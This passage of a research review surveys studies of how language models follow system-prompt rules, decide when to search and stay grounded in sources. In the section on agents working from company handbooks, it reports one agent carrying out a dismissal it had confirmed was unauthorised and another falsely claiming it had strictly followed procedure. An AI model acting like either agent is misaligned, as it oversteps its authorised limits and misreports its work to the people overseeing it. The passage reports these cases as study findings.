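Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, designed a test that excluded the second explanation. He gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of one-word substitutions, so no rule could interfere with the sense of the text or with another rule. Accuracy still fell as the list grew. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the figure of 37 doesn't carry over to current ones. But the result shows that a longer list can reduce accuracy even when the rules don't clash.

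Each study has a single author, and Eliav's has not been peer reviewed. A larger test, IFScale, had similar results. According to Kutomanov's review of earlier work, IFScale tested whether 20 models could include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best model included only 68% of them when given all 500. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the start.

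A deployed prompt with hundreds of rules may still work, despite the zero at 80 rules, because most of its rules are irrelevant to any one answer. Claude's instructions about song lyrics don't apply to a question about interest rates, whereas all of Eliav's rules applied to every essay. These tests show what happens when many rules apply at once, and a research answer can come close to that if it must follow rules on sources, quotation, length, dates and tone.

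Putting rules in the system prompt didn't reliably help either. Eliav ran each test twice, once with the rules in the system prompt and once with them in the user's message. At 160 rules, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, while Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A system prompt's higher authority is meant to settle conflicts between instructions, and these tests didn't include any.

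Instructions from real agents mix several kinds of rule. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 agent tasks, with an average of 11.9 requirements each. Kutomanov reports that even the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. Models did worst on requirements with complex structure, such as "if this, then that", and on rules for using tools. An instruction to search when unsure combines both, since it sets a condition for using a tool.

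A later test suggests that newer models do better, though it isn't directly comparable. Experts wrote the 1,645 dialogues in AdvancedIF, also in Kutomanov's review, and some of them test whether a model follows a system prompt. Each dialogue has up to 20 criteria, and an answer has to meet them all. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode averaged 77.9%. Another model graded the answers, which may have made the scores too high.

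### Long conversations

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following a rule through a 50-turn conversation. They extracted rules from real chats, such as using no pronouns or making every response snarky, and removed any that models tended to follow without being told. Simulated users then asked everyday questions, and another model judged each reply.

Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first and last turns when the first turn stated one rule, and by 38% when it stated three. It fell by 63% when the three rules were given one at a time, partly because those conversations began with only one rule to follow. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule and 25% with three stated together. Ten of the 11 models have openly available weights and many are small, so a current commercial model would probably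 do better than these averages.

When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, even late in the conversation, so the length of the conversation alone can't explain the decline. How far back the rule is seems to matter, although accuracy fell faster after a replacement than at the start.

The rules in *SEQUOR* came from users, not from a system prompt. When a conversation grew too long for a model, the researchers kept only a sliding window of it, which may have removed the first turn and the rule with it. A harness normally resends the system prompt with every turn. Compliance could decline less for a system prompt because it is resent, or because models are trained to give it more weight, but the experiment didn't measure this difference.

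Repeating rules helps models follow them. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test in which models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while the user gradually added format requirements. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points, so many failures had come from models losing track of rules scattered through the conversation. Kutomanov also cites a 2026 study by Mittal that gave models format rules together with a demanding task. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly fell for prohibitions. If this carries over to search agents, a difficult question should reduce compliance less for a ban on certain sources than for a request for a source list at the end.

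### Long tool results

An agent that searches may read many pages between its system prompt and its answer. The closest test of this situation is *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Surge AI. The researchers put agents in simulated companies with email, chat, calendars and files, and asked them to do office work according to a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each of the 65 tasks had its own version of a handbook, so a model couldn't rely on having seen the rules before. A typical run took about 30 tool calls, and a program checked the results.

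The researchers tested 30 configurations of 20 models and ran each task four times. Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, meeting every requirement in 36.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 23.5%, and most others scored lower. Many failures were near misses. When the researchers allowed one failed requirement, the score for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9% to about 46%. More reasoning helped some models, but GPT-5.5 scored 21.5% at both reasoning settings.

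In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but the inbox contained a dismissal order from a vice president who wasn't one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that the researchers examined. In one, it searched for written authorisation from the two people, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway. In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an insurance request based on a lab result that was one day too old, without opening the file, and then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

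Panavas and colleagues conclude that models treat a standing document as one more retrieved source, whose influence fades over turns and tool calls. The failures they describe fit this, but the researchers didn't compare the same task with short and long tool results. Some agents may have failed because the rules were complicated, or because an order from a boss looked legitimate. The handbook was also a file the agent had to open, which gives it a weaker position than a system prompt. The scores show that agents often break standing rules during long tasks, but they don't show how much of that is due to length.

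### Built-in search and a one-line answer

Search can also make models less likely to follow an instruction that has nothing to do with searching. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt that told models to give only the final answer, with no explanation or conversational filler, even if they used a search tool. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one source.

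In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 used Anthropic's built-in search and began 78.1% of its answers with "Based on the search results" or similar words. Its median answer was 353 characters long, compared with 13 without search. Among the answers that failed an exact-match test, 62.3% still contained the correct answer. A human reader would hardly mind the extra text, but a program expecting only a name might reject the reply.

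The researchers, who work at the delivery company DoorDash, instead propose software that runs the search separately, through an outside provider, and returns the results to the model as ordinary tool output. With this design, the median answer was again 13 characters and none began with "Based on". Built-in search was still more accurate on questions about recent events, averaging 72.6% across five models, against 68.0% for the researchers' system with its best-scoring search provider.

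How often this happens is unclear. The researchers describe one affected run of Claude Sonnet 4 and one example from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they don't claim that built-in search always changes the format. Their main results suggest that the affected run wasn't typical. An answer that begins "Based on the search results" can't match a bare name, so at most 21.9% of answers in that run could have been exact matches. Yet in the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 with built-in search got 32.6% exact matches on the same questions. Those results must come from a different run or from answers cleaned up before scoring.

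The comparison also doesn't identify a cause. Built-in search returns different results from the DoorDash system, presents them differently, and may include hidden instructions from the provider. Anthropic's tool also attaches citations, which may lead the model to write sentences around them. Both models are more than a year old. Even so, a developer who tests a format rule without search should test it again with search on.

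### Why "search when unsure" is harder to check

A program can check an answer's format in a fraction of a second and get the same result every time. *How Language Models Choose Sides* used rules about format, wording and style for this reason, and it leaves open whether the findings extend to rules about meaning. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) argues that the simple rules in existing tests bear little resemblance to those in real applications. Its test uses 14 prompts adapted from public collections of chatbots, with 239 handwritten cases in which a user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it. To grade the answers, the researchers had to write separate instructions for a judge model for each system prompt.

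Judge models also make errors. Kutomanov reports that in a test with ten simultaneous rules, a judge model found that 65.7% of answers followed them all, while a program found that only 21.3% did. The program could check the answers because the rules concerned format. There may be no program that can check a rule such as "favour original sources", so a judge model's leniency could go undetected.

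The instruction "search when unsure" adds a further difficulty because it depends on the model's assessment of its own knowledge. The log of tool calls shows whether the agent searched, but not whether the model was unsure. Suppose an agent gives last quarter's interest rate from memory. It may have been unsure and failed to search, which would violate the instruction. Or it may have been confident but wrong, in which case it followed the instruction and still gave the user a false answer. A more forceful instruction might help in the first case, but the second requires the model to assess its own knowledge more accurately.

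Researchers can ask a model the same question several times with search switched off and count the correct answers. This measures the model's accuracy without search rather than its confidence, and a model can be consistently wrong without any sign of doubt. Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is also generated text and may not reflect what determined whether it searched.

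A developer can avoid part of the problem by basing a rule on the question rather than on the model's confidence, as Anthropic did with the "search first" block in Claude Opus 4.7's prompt. Testers can label in advance which questions the rule covers, then use the search log to calculate how often the model complied.

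## How far can an instruction change whether an agent searches?

In the most direct comparison available, changing a model's search instructions altered the number of prompts it searched on by about a quarter at most, while switching models under the same instructions could more than triple that number. The comparison comes from a September 2026 study led by the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (Amani et al.).

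### The same 1,000 prompts

The researchers took their 1,000 prompts from chats donated by ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had originally searched when answering half of them. The researchers used only the first message of each conversation, so no model needed earlier context, and excluded prompts with personal information. They sent all the prompts to one model from each of four companies, gave each model a search tool, and let it decide whether to search.

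DeepSeek-v4-flash searched on 584 prompts and Grok-4.3 on 766, compared with 140 for GPT-5.3-chat and 825 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ordinary use would produce lower rates, because the researchers deliberately included many prompts that had triggered a search. In the donated histories, which go back to a time when these chatbots seldom searched, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of turns and Claude in under 3%.

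ChatGPT had searched on 500 of these prompts, so GPT-5.3-chat must have skipped the search on at least 360 of them. Users may have been talking to a different OpenAI model, and the app's system prompt may have encouraged searching more than the API does. Some users may also have turned search on themselves.

The models also differed in how many queries they sent when they searched. GPT-5.3-chat sent 279 queries in total, DeepSeek 1,657, Claude 2,000 and Grok 2,885. Grok searched on fewer prompts than Claude but averaged 3.8 queries on each, compared with Claude's 2.4.

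These counts can't show how much of the difference comes from instructions. Each company trains its own model, runs its own search engine and may add text that outsiders never see. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the model, a test has to change one and keep the other fixed.

### Swapping the instructions

Amani and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models whose system prompts outsiders had extracted and posted online: GPT-5.3-chat, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. o4-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They copied the parts of the prompts about web search, rearranged them into a common format and sent each version to each model as a developer message.

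The three texts differ in tone and detail. The o4-mini text describes browsing as "absolutely critical" whenever the model is even remotely uncertain that its knowledge is current and complete, and instructs it to "err on the side of over-browsing". The GPT-4.1-mini text is a short, calm list of four situations that call for a search, such as local information and obscure facts. The GPT-5.3-chat text is the most detailed, listing nine kinds of request that call for a search and several that don't, including greetings, creative writing and translating text the user has supplied.

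| Model answering | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's | With o4-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

o4-mini made 634 searches with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, a 25% fall. GPT-5.3-chat's searches rose 21%, from 140 to 169, when it was given o4-mini's instructions. With their own instructions, the two models were 494 searches apart. Changing o4-mini's instructions closed 156 of that gap, and changing GPT-5.3-chat's closed 29.

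Different instructions changed a model's number of searches by at most 162, with o4-mini ranging from 478 to 640. Under the same instructions, the models that searched most and least differed by at least 338 searches. The choice of model therefore mattered at least twice as much as the wording in every such comparison, and usually far more. GPT-4.1-mini hardly responded to the wording, so most of the evidence that instructions matter comes from o4-mini.

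GPT-5.3-chat's text reduced searching even though it gives more reasons to search than either of the others, probably because of its list of exclusions. Many people use chatbots to rewrite or translate text, and o4-mini's own instructions don't rule out searching for such requests. The researchers didn't test the text without the exclusions, so this explanation is a guess. Even so, a developer can't judge how much searching a prompt will produce by counting its reasons to search.

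GPT-5.3-chat answered 831 prompts without searching, even when told to browse if remotely uncertain. It may still have been following the instruction, which depends partly on the model's own confidence. The researchers didn't label which prompts needed a search, so their counts show how the instructions changed the model's behavior but not whether it complied.

The setup may also understate how much OpenAI itself could change search behavior with a prompt. The researchers used reverse-engineered text, which may be incomplete, and sent it as a developer message, which ranks below OpenAI's own system messages. If OpenAI's programming interface already supplies search guidance, the models had two sets of instructions and would have given the researchers' set less weight.

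None of the three texts told a model to always search or never search, and such an instruction would presumably have a larger effect. The researchers report a single count for each combination, with no range of uncertainty, so small differences, such as that between 634 and 640, may be chance. They swapped instructions only among OpenAI's models, so the gap between GPT-5.3-chat and Claude remains unexplained.

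### Whether more searching helps

A developer who wants more searches presumably wants better answers. The table below gives the full results of the test in which Amani and colleagues switched search off for prompts that had triggered a search. A judge model, gpt-5.6-luna, scored the answers out of 5, and each cell shows the score with search, then without.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
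|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 / 2.81 | 3.52 / 2.56 | 4.06 / 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 / 2.50 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 3.74 / 3.48 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 / 3.30 | 4.13 / 3.57 | 4.24 / 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 / 3.41 | 3.47 / 3.30 | 3.72 / 3.85 |

Search raised every score for GPT-5.3-chat, DeepSeek and Grok, although Grok's gain in relevance was not statistically significant. Claude's results were mixed, with a drop in factuality and a slight drop in relevance.

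The gain in factuality is smaller for models that search more, falling from 0.69 for GPT-5.3-chat to 0.63 for DeepSeek, 0.51 for Grok and −0.12 for Claude. This may be because models that seldom search do so mainly when they can't answer a question otherwise, while models that nearly always search also look up many answers they could give without it. But four models are too few to establish the pattern, and each was scored on different prompts and used a different search engine.

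The researchers never ran the reverse test of making a model search on prompts where it had chosen not to, so their results can reveal wasted searches but not missed ones. GPT-5.3-chat had a good average factuality score of 3.97 on the 860 prompts it answered without searching, but some of those answers might have been better with a search. In the swap experiment, the researchers counted searches but didn't score the answers, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.3-chat's 29 extra searches under o4-mini's instructions improved anything.

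Another weak point is that the judge must decide whether the information is up to date, but its prompt includes only the user's question and the answer. A judge relying on its own memory could mark a correct report of last week's news as false, which would count against answers based on a search.

Human graders also had trouble scoring factuality consistently. Three annotators scored 30 responses, and pairs of them were within a point of each other about 87% of the time. But after correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.005, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers point out that agreement can come out this low if one annotator consistently scores lower than another. Even so, the low figure is another reason to give little weight to Claude's small drop. GPT-5.3-chat's gains are more convincing because they are much larger and appear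 on all three measures.

A second study, *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), graded answers differently. It assembled 3,077 real questions from chatbot conversations that other projects had collected between 2023 and 2025. For questions with short, checkable answers, it compared three models with the search tool on and off. An automated fact-checker split each answer into claims, searched Google for evidence and gave a score from 0 to 1.

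GPT-5.4 scored 0.890 without search and 0.896 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by a statistically significant amount, from 0.867 to 0.916. The researchers tested only for improvement, so we can't tell whether Claude's drop was more than chance. But search didn't improve Claude Sonnet 4.6's factuality in either study, even though the two studies used different questions and graders.

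Ceron and colleagues had expected search to help. They suggest that smaller models may benefit more, but call this speculation because companies don't disclose their models' sizes. The gains could be small because a model can answer the questions from memory, such as which foods are high in protein or when the first child labour law was passed. All three models already scored close to 0.9 without search. They also may not have used the search tool for every question, even when it was available.

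### Words that trigger a search

The benefit is much clearer when a model can't already know the answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 multiple-choice questions. Half ask for well-known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half ask about a detail from a news article dated 17 or 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers know. For example, one asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question includes the option "not enough information".

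With search available, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the news questions rose from 37% to 83%, and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%. Both models searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions but on only 2 of the 200 general ones.

Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the news questions and none of the general ones. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. It answered the other 152 news questions without searching and chose "not enough information" on 90 of them, although a search could have supplied the missing information. This doesn't prove that the model had detected a gap in its knowledge, since it may just favour that option when a question looks difficult. But an instruction such as "search before you say that you don't know" might help in these cases.

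The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but those results are of little use for judging when the models chose to search. The researchers' software recorded a search on every Gemini run, whether or not the model had searched. They hadn't checked that it detected Claude's searches correctly, and a limit on output length may have cut off some of Claude's answers. All five models are more than a year old.

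The more general finding concerns wording. Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained a time cue, such as a year, "recent" or "today". Only one general question did. The models searched much more often when a cue was present:

| Model | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The questions without a time cue needed a search just as much, so the models were responding partly to the wording and not only to whether they could answer without searching. For example, "What did the central bank decide on Thursday?" has a time cue, while "What is the central bank's main interest rate?" has none, though its answer goes out of date just as quickly. An instruction like Anthropic's "search first" block may therefore work less well on the second question, because the model must first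 identify it as a question about the present.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan looked for these cues only after collecting the results, using a crude list of words. Questions with and without cues may differ in other ways, such as how obscure they are. Asking the same question with and without the time word would be a better test.

The experiment also included an instruction to search only if the user "asks for current, real-time information" or for obscure facts the model didn't know. When the researchers checked their code, they found that GPT-5 mini had never received this instruction or the rest of the shared system prompt. Grok had received it along with an irrelevant line about extracting invoice data. The other three models had received it as planned.

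This makes Mistral's low search rate harder to interpret. Many of the news questions don't explicitly ask for current information, so Mistral may have been following the instruction too literally. Its drop from 34% to 2% fits that explanation. But Grok received the same instruction and searched on nine in ten news questions, so it can't affect every model the same way. GPT-5 mini didn't receive it and still searched less often without a time cue, so the instruction can't fully explain why cues matter.

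The researchers didn't run any model both with and without the sentence, so its effect is unknown. Someone who read only the intended prompt might have concluded that GPT-5 mini was told to search sparingly and still searched at the right times. Anyone testing an instruction needs to check the text the model actually received.

### Forcing a search in software

A developer who needs a search every time can force one with the software settings described earlier, or run the search separately if the model doesn't accept those settings. Neither method depends on whether the model follows the prompt.

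Forcing a search overrides the model's judgement about when searching is useful, and that judgement can be quite good. On the 400 benchmark questions, forcing would have added searches on the 17 news questions that GPT-5 mini answered without one. It would also have added 198 searches on general questions, which models already answered correctly from memory at least 98.5% of the time. Forcing a search also doesn't guarantee a good query or a correct reading of the results.

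A developer could also force a search only when a question contains a time cue. On this benchmark, that rule would force a search on 117 of the 200 news questions and cause only one needless search. It would add about 70 searches for Mistral Small but few for GPT-5 mini, which already searched on 98% of questions with a cue. These figures make the rule look better than it is, because the benchmark's general questions contain almost no time words. Real users might ask for help with a "recent" disagreement or a poem about "today", which would trigger needless searches.

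### Training a model to search

Another option is to change the model's search behavior through training. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models, which are cheap to run but have less knowledge. Even though it had less knowledge to draw on, Qwen3-1.7B averaged only 1.72 searches per question on questions that require combining several facts, compared with 3.02 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. The prompt for this task said to "always and directly use" the search engine, but the small models either invented answers or failed to write the search request in the required format.

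The usual way to train a small model for such work is to have it imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues tried this with successful runs from Qwen3-32B, and the small model's average rose only to 1.89 searches. The larger model had sometimes relied on its memory in those runs, so the small one was learning to rely on knowledge it didn't have.

The researchers then changed the examples. They told the large model to act as if it knew nothing about the world and to verify every fact by searching. They kept only runs that reached a good enough answer and consistently used search, and threw out any with phrases like "I remember". After training on these examples, the small model averaged 2.47 searches.

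Its score on HotpotQA, a test with this kind of question, rose from 42.3 to 57.6 out of 100. Ordinary imitation reached 47.9, and an untrained model nearly five times as large scored 58.2. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder search task, the two training methods scored almost the same, 10.0 and 10.1.

Training clearly increased searching where the existing instruction hadn't prompted enough of it. It's less clear how much a stronger instruction could have increased it without training, because the published results don't include the untrained small model with the "know nothing" prompt.

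The researchers also tested whether small models should search only when unsure. They estimated a model's confidence from its internal activations and had it answer the queries it was most confident about from memory. When Qwen3-32B did this for 10% of its queries, its score fell by 0.6 points, while the trained small model's score fell by 15.0. Answering only 5% from memory still lowered the small model's score by 4.8 points, partly because one question can take several queries and a wrong answer to one can spoil the rest. So "search when unsure" may be a reasonable instruction for a large model but a bad one for a small model.

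### Letting software write the prompt

Developers can also automate prompt writing. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, had a model attempt tasks under several competing system prompts. The software ranked the prompts by results, and a model reviewed the attempts made under the best prompt and edited that prompt. Repeating these steps produced a growing set of prompts. The researchers could combine this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make successful attempts more likely.

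Researchers compared improved prompts with reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with openly available weights. On questions that required a search engine, the model answered 34.0% correctly with improved prompts alone, 44.2% with reinforcement learning alone and 48.6% with both. On mathematics problems, though, prompts alone did about as well as reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that prompts are good at conveying knowledge that can be put into words, while training is better for practical skill that comes from repetition. Search may depend more on practical skill.

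The search task had only 64 test questions, so the 4.4-point gain from adding prompts to training amounts to about three questions. Training's 10-point lead over prompts is larger, but it comes from the same small test.

One of the evolved prompts told the model to label each search result as verified or not verified, based on the reliability of the source and whether the result contained the exact phrase, and to keep going until a result passed. That would probably increase the number of searches, but Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, not how often the model searched. This kind of optimiser also selects prompts by their score, so if the score does not penalise extra searches, a prompt gains nothing by limiting them.

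### The cost of searching too much or too little

Each search adds time, and usually money. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, training raised the small model's searches from 1.72 to 2.47 per question, and its average response time rose from about 1.8 to 3.1 seconds, still much faster than the large model's 10.3 seconds. On the 1,000 prompts from Amani and colleagues, Grok sent about ten times as many queries as GPT-5.3-chat, so a company's choice of model can affect its search bill far more than any instruction tested so far.

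Unnecessary searches can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Over-searching was worse in reasoning models, when search results were irrelevant, and in longer conversations, where one unnecessary search could lead to more. Changing the query or the retrieval reduced it somewhat, but neither taught the models to search only when it was useful. Models were significantly better at abstaining when the search results contained evidence against an answer.

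Agents that search too little give confident answers without evidence. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan took the search tool away, GPT-5 mini still answered 101 of the 200 news questions and got about 28 of those wrong. The multiple-choice format probably kept that number down, because a model can rule out unlikely options, which it can't do when a user asks an open question.

An unnecessary search is also easier to notice than a missed one. It appears in the log and on the bill, while the only sign of a missed search may be an outdated answer, such as an old interest rate stated as if it were current. A developer who measures only speed and cost will therefore tend to write instructions that discourage searching. When users ask about prices, laws or medical advice, wasting a few seconds on a search is usually better than risking an outdated answer. Searching is unlikely to help with translation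 or casual conversation.

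## Does an agent told to rely on its sources do so?

A system prompt that names one source shifts a model towards that source, but the model still gives weight to the others. In a late 2025 test where the prompt supplied a document and told models to use nothing else, the best model gave a fully supported answer about three-quarters of the time. Agents that must find their own documents often answer without opening them. A single false article at the top of the search results can mislead these agents, even if the prompt warns that sources may be wrong.

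### When memory and the document disagree

Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive on 1 March 2026, succeeding Alex Chriss. Suppose a developer's system prompt includes "answer only from the documents", and a user asks who runs PayPal.

| Situation | Model remembers | Page names | Answer from the page alone | Answer from memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before the change, recent page | Chriss | Lores | Lores (right) | Chriss (wrong) |
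| Model trained after the change, old page | Lores | Chriss | Chriss (wrong) | Lores (right) |

A model that follows the instruction is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and the instruction doesn't help it tell the two apart. The date on the page might help, but a model that relied on its memory instead of the page because of the date would be breaking the instruction.

The rule is also hard to follow exactly, because a model can't switch its memory off. The parameters that store Chriss's name also let it read the page. To follow the rule, the model has to keep using what it knows about English and about companies while holding back facts that contradict the page or that the page leaves out. If the page names Lores without giving his start date, the model shouldn't add "since March", even though that is true.

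An agent's memory and its source can also agree and both be out of date, in which case relying more on the source does not correct the answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna searched PayPal's site, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an outdated article from the site.

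### Telling a model which source to use

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested system prompts that each allowed the model to use only one source. They ran this test only on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, using multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before the question, the model might receive a one-sentence suggestion from the user, from "documents" or from both. For example, if the question was where a revolving door serves as a security measure (the answer is a bank), a misleading suggestion would be "The answer is department store, I assume" or "The answer is department store, documents say."

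The neutral system prompt only told the model to reply with a letter. The other versions also told it to use only the document, only the user's statement or only its own knowledge.

To measure reliance, the researchers estimated how much three things multiplied the odds of a correct answer: knowing the answer without help, a correct suggestion from the user and a correct suggestion from the documents. Reliance on memory is the first number as a share of all three. For Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, with the neutral prompt and common-sense questions, the calculation is

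17.44 / (17.44 + 11.37 + 22.46) ≈ 34%.

The share for the mathematics questions was 57%, which brought the average to 45.6%. Telling the agent to use only its own knowledge raised the average to 60.0%. These percentages compare the strength of three influences, so they don't mean that 60% of the answers came from memory.

The researchers also measured resistance to false statements, which is how often the model kept a right answer after the user or the documents suggested a wrong one. They included only questions that the model answered correctly with no suggestion. Averaged over the two sources, resistance was 0.453 with the neutral prompt. It rose to 0.565 with an instruction to use only the model's own knowledge and fell to 0.332 with an instruction to use only the user's statement. An instruction to use only the documents also lowered it.

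If the model fully obeyed "use only your own knowledge", its resistance would be close to 1. Its resistance was 0.565, so it still abandoned a correct answer more than four times in ten. When its own answer was wrong, it was also as likely as before to accept a correct suggestion, although the instruction told it to ignore all suggestions. Li and colleagues recommend this instruction as a simple way to make a model more reliable, but it worked well partly because the model did not fully obey it and still accepted those corrections.

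The thinking-mode test may understate the effect because Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning under a separate system prompt without the source instruction. The researchers added the instruction only when the model chose its answer letter. They found the same pattern in non-thinking mode, which has no separate reasoning step.

Nobody can assume that other models would respond to these instructions in the same way. Some results without source instructions do extend further, because Li and colleagues tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families:

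- In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, a statement credited to documents had more influence than one credited to the user. Post-training strengthened this preference in the Llama and Qwen families.
- Models accepted correct suggestions far more readily than they resisted wrong ones. Average acceptance was between 0.78 and 0.90, depending on the source and question set, while average resistance was between 0.31 and 0.41.
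- The preference for documents nearly vanished when the suggestion was a natural sentence about the question instead of a bare "the answer is".
- Models gave more weight to whichever suggestion came immediately before the question.

All of these models are old by now. The "documents" were also only one sentence long, which gave the models almost nothing to judge them by, so the results reflect how models respond to a label more than how they read a page.

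### Answers restricted to a supplied document

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses real documents of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Each test includes a system instruction such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025) announced the benchmark's second version. Kaggle, a data science platform, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

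Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each answer. An answer fails if it contains a factual claim that the supplied text doesn't support. It also fails if it avoids the question, since a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. For example, one question is which famous economists a text on economic systems mentions. A model that included Keynes because he is a famous economist would fail if the text didn't name him.

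*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, and the table shows results for ten of them. The last column comes from a separate closed-book test of factual knowledge.

| Model | Answers restricted to the document | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
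| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

More knowledge doesn't make a model better at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro had much more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on a test of this skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash had about half as much knowledge as o3 but scored nearly twice as high on the same test.

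These scores are probably too low, because the judges are strict. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human ratings of 320 answers. Calculated from the published error rates, the acceptance rates were about 79% for the humans, about 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 64% for GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted about half of the 68 answers that humans rejected, and GPT-5 accepted about a third. Because the judges made mistakes in both directions, small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that the models really differ.

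More recent scores are hard to find. In March 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter reported that GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding leaderboard with 76.17%. The figure is secondhand and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, but it suggests only modest progress.

The benchmark always includes the instruction, so it measures compliance but not how much the instruction changes a model's behaviour. It also doesn't test whether the document is true, so a model passes if it repeats an error in the document and fails if it corrects the error from memory without saying so.

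### Pages that agents find but don't open

FACTS Grounding puts the document in the prompt, but a search agent usually sees only a list of results with short extracts, called snippets, and has to open a page to read the rest. Walters and colleagues tested how often agents open the page. They collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, including footballers' clubs, company revenues and drug labels.

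Many of the prompts come in pairs, with one true claim and one false. For example, one prompt asks whether "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" is accurate, which it is, and the other names Manchester City, his previous club. The pairs help detect models that tend to agree with any claim, since they would get the first prompt right and the second wrong. Without search, accuracy on these claims was close to chance, between 46% and 58%. Search raised it by 27 to 42 percentage points.

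The researchers tested Luna with OpenAI's own search. They also gave Luna and six configurations of openly available models the same fixed list of ten search results for each fact, which always included a page with the correct information. With the fixed list, gpt-oss-120b answered without opening a page in 2.6% of runs, compared with 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. Luna answered without opening a page in 9.9% of runs with the fixed list and 53.6% with OpenAI's search. Luna's two figures cover slightly different sets of prompts, but the gap suggests that the harness affects how much a model reads.

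| What the agent did | Answers graded | Share that gave the outdated value |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 1,366 | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 990 | 1.7% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 632 | 1.3% |

Only about a fifth of these answers cited a page that the agent had opened. The rest may still have used the evidence, since many prompts didn't ask for a citation and snippets often contain the answer. For sports facts, 72% of the search result lists included a snippet naming the current club, but 70% included one naming the old club.

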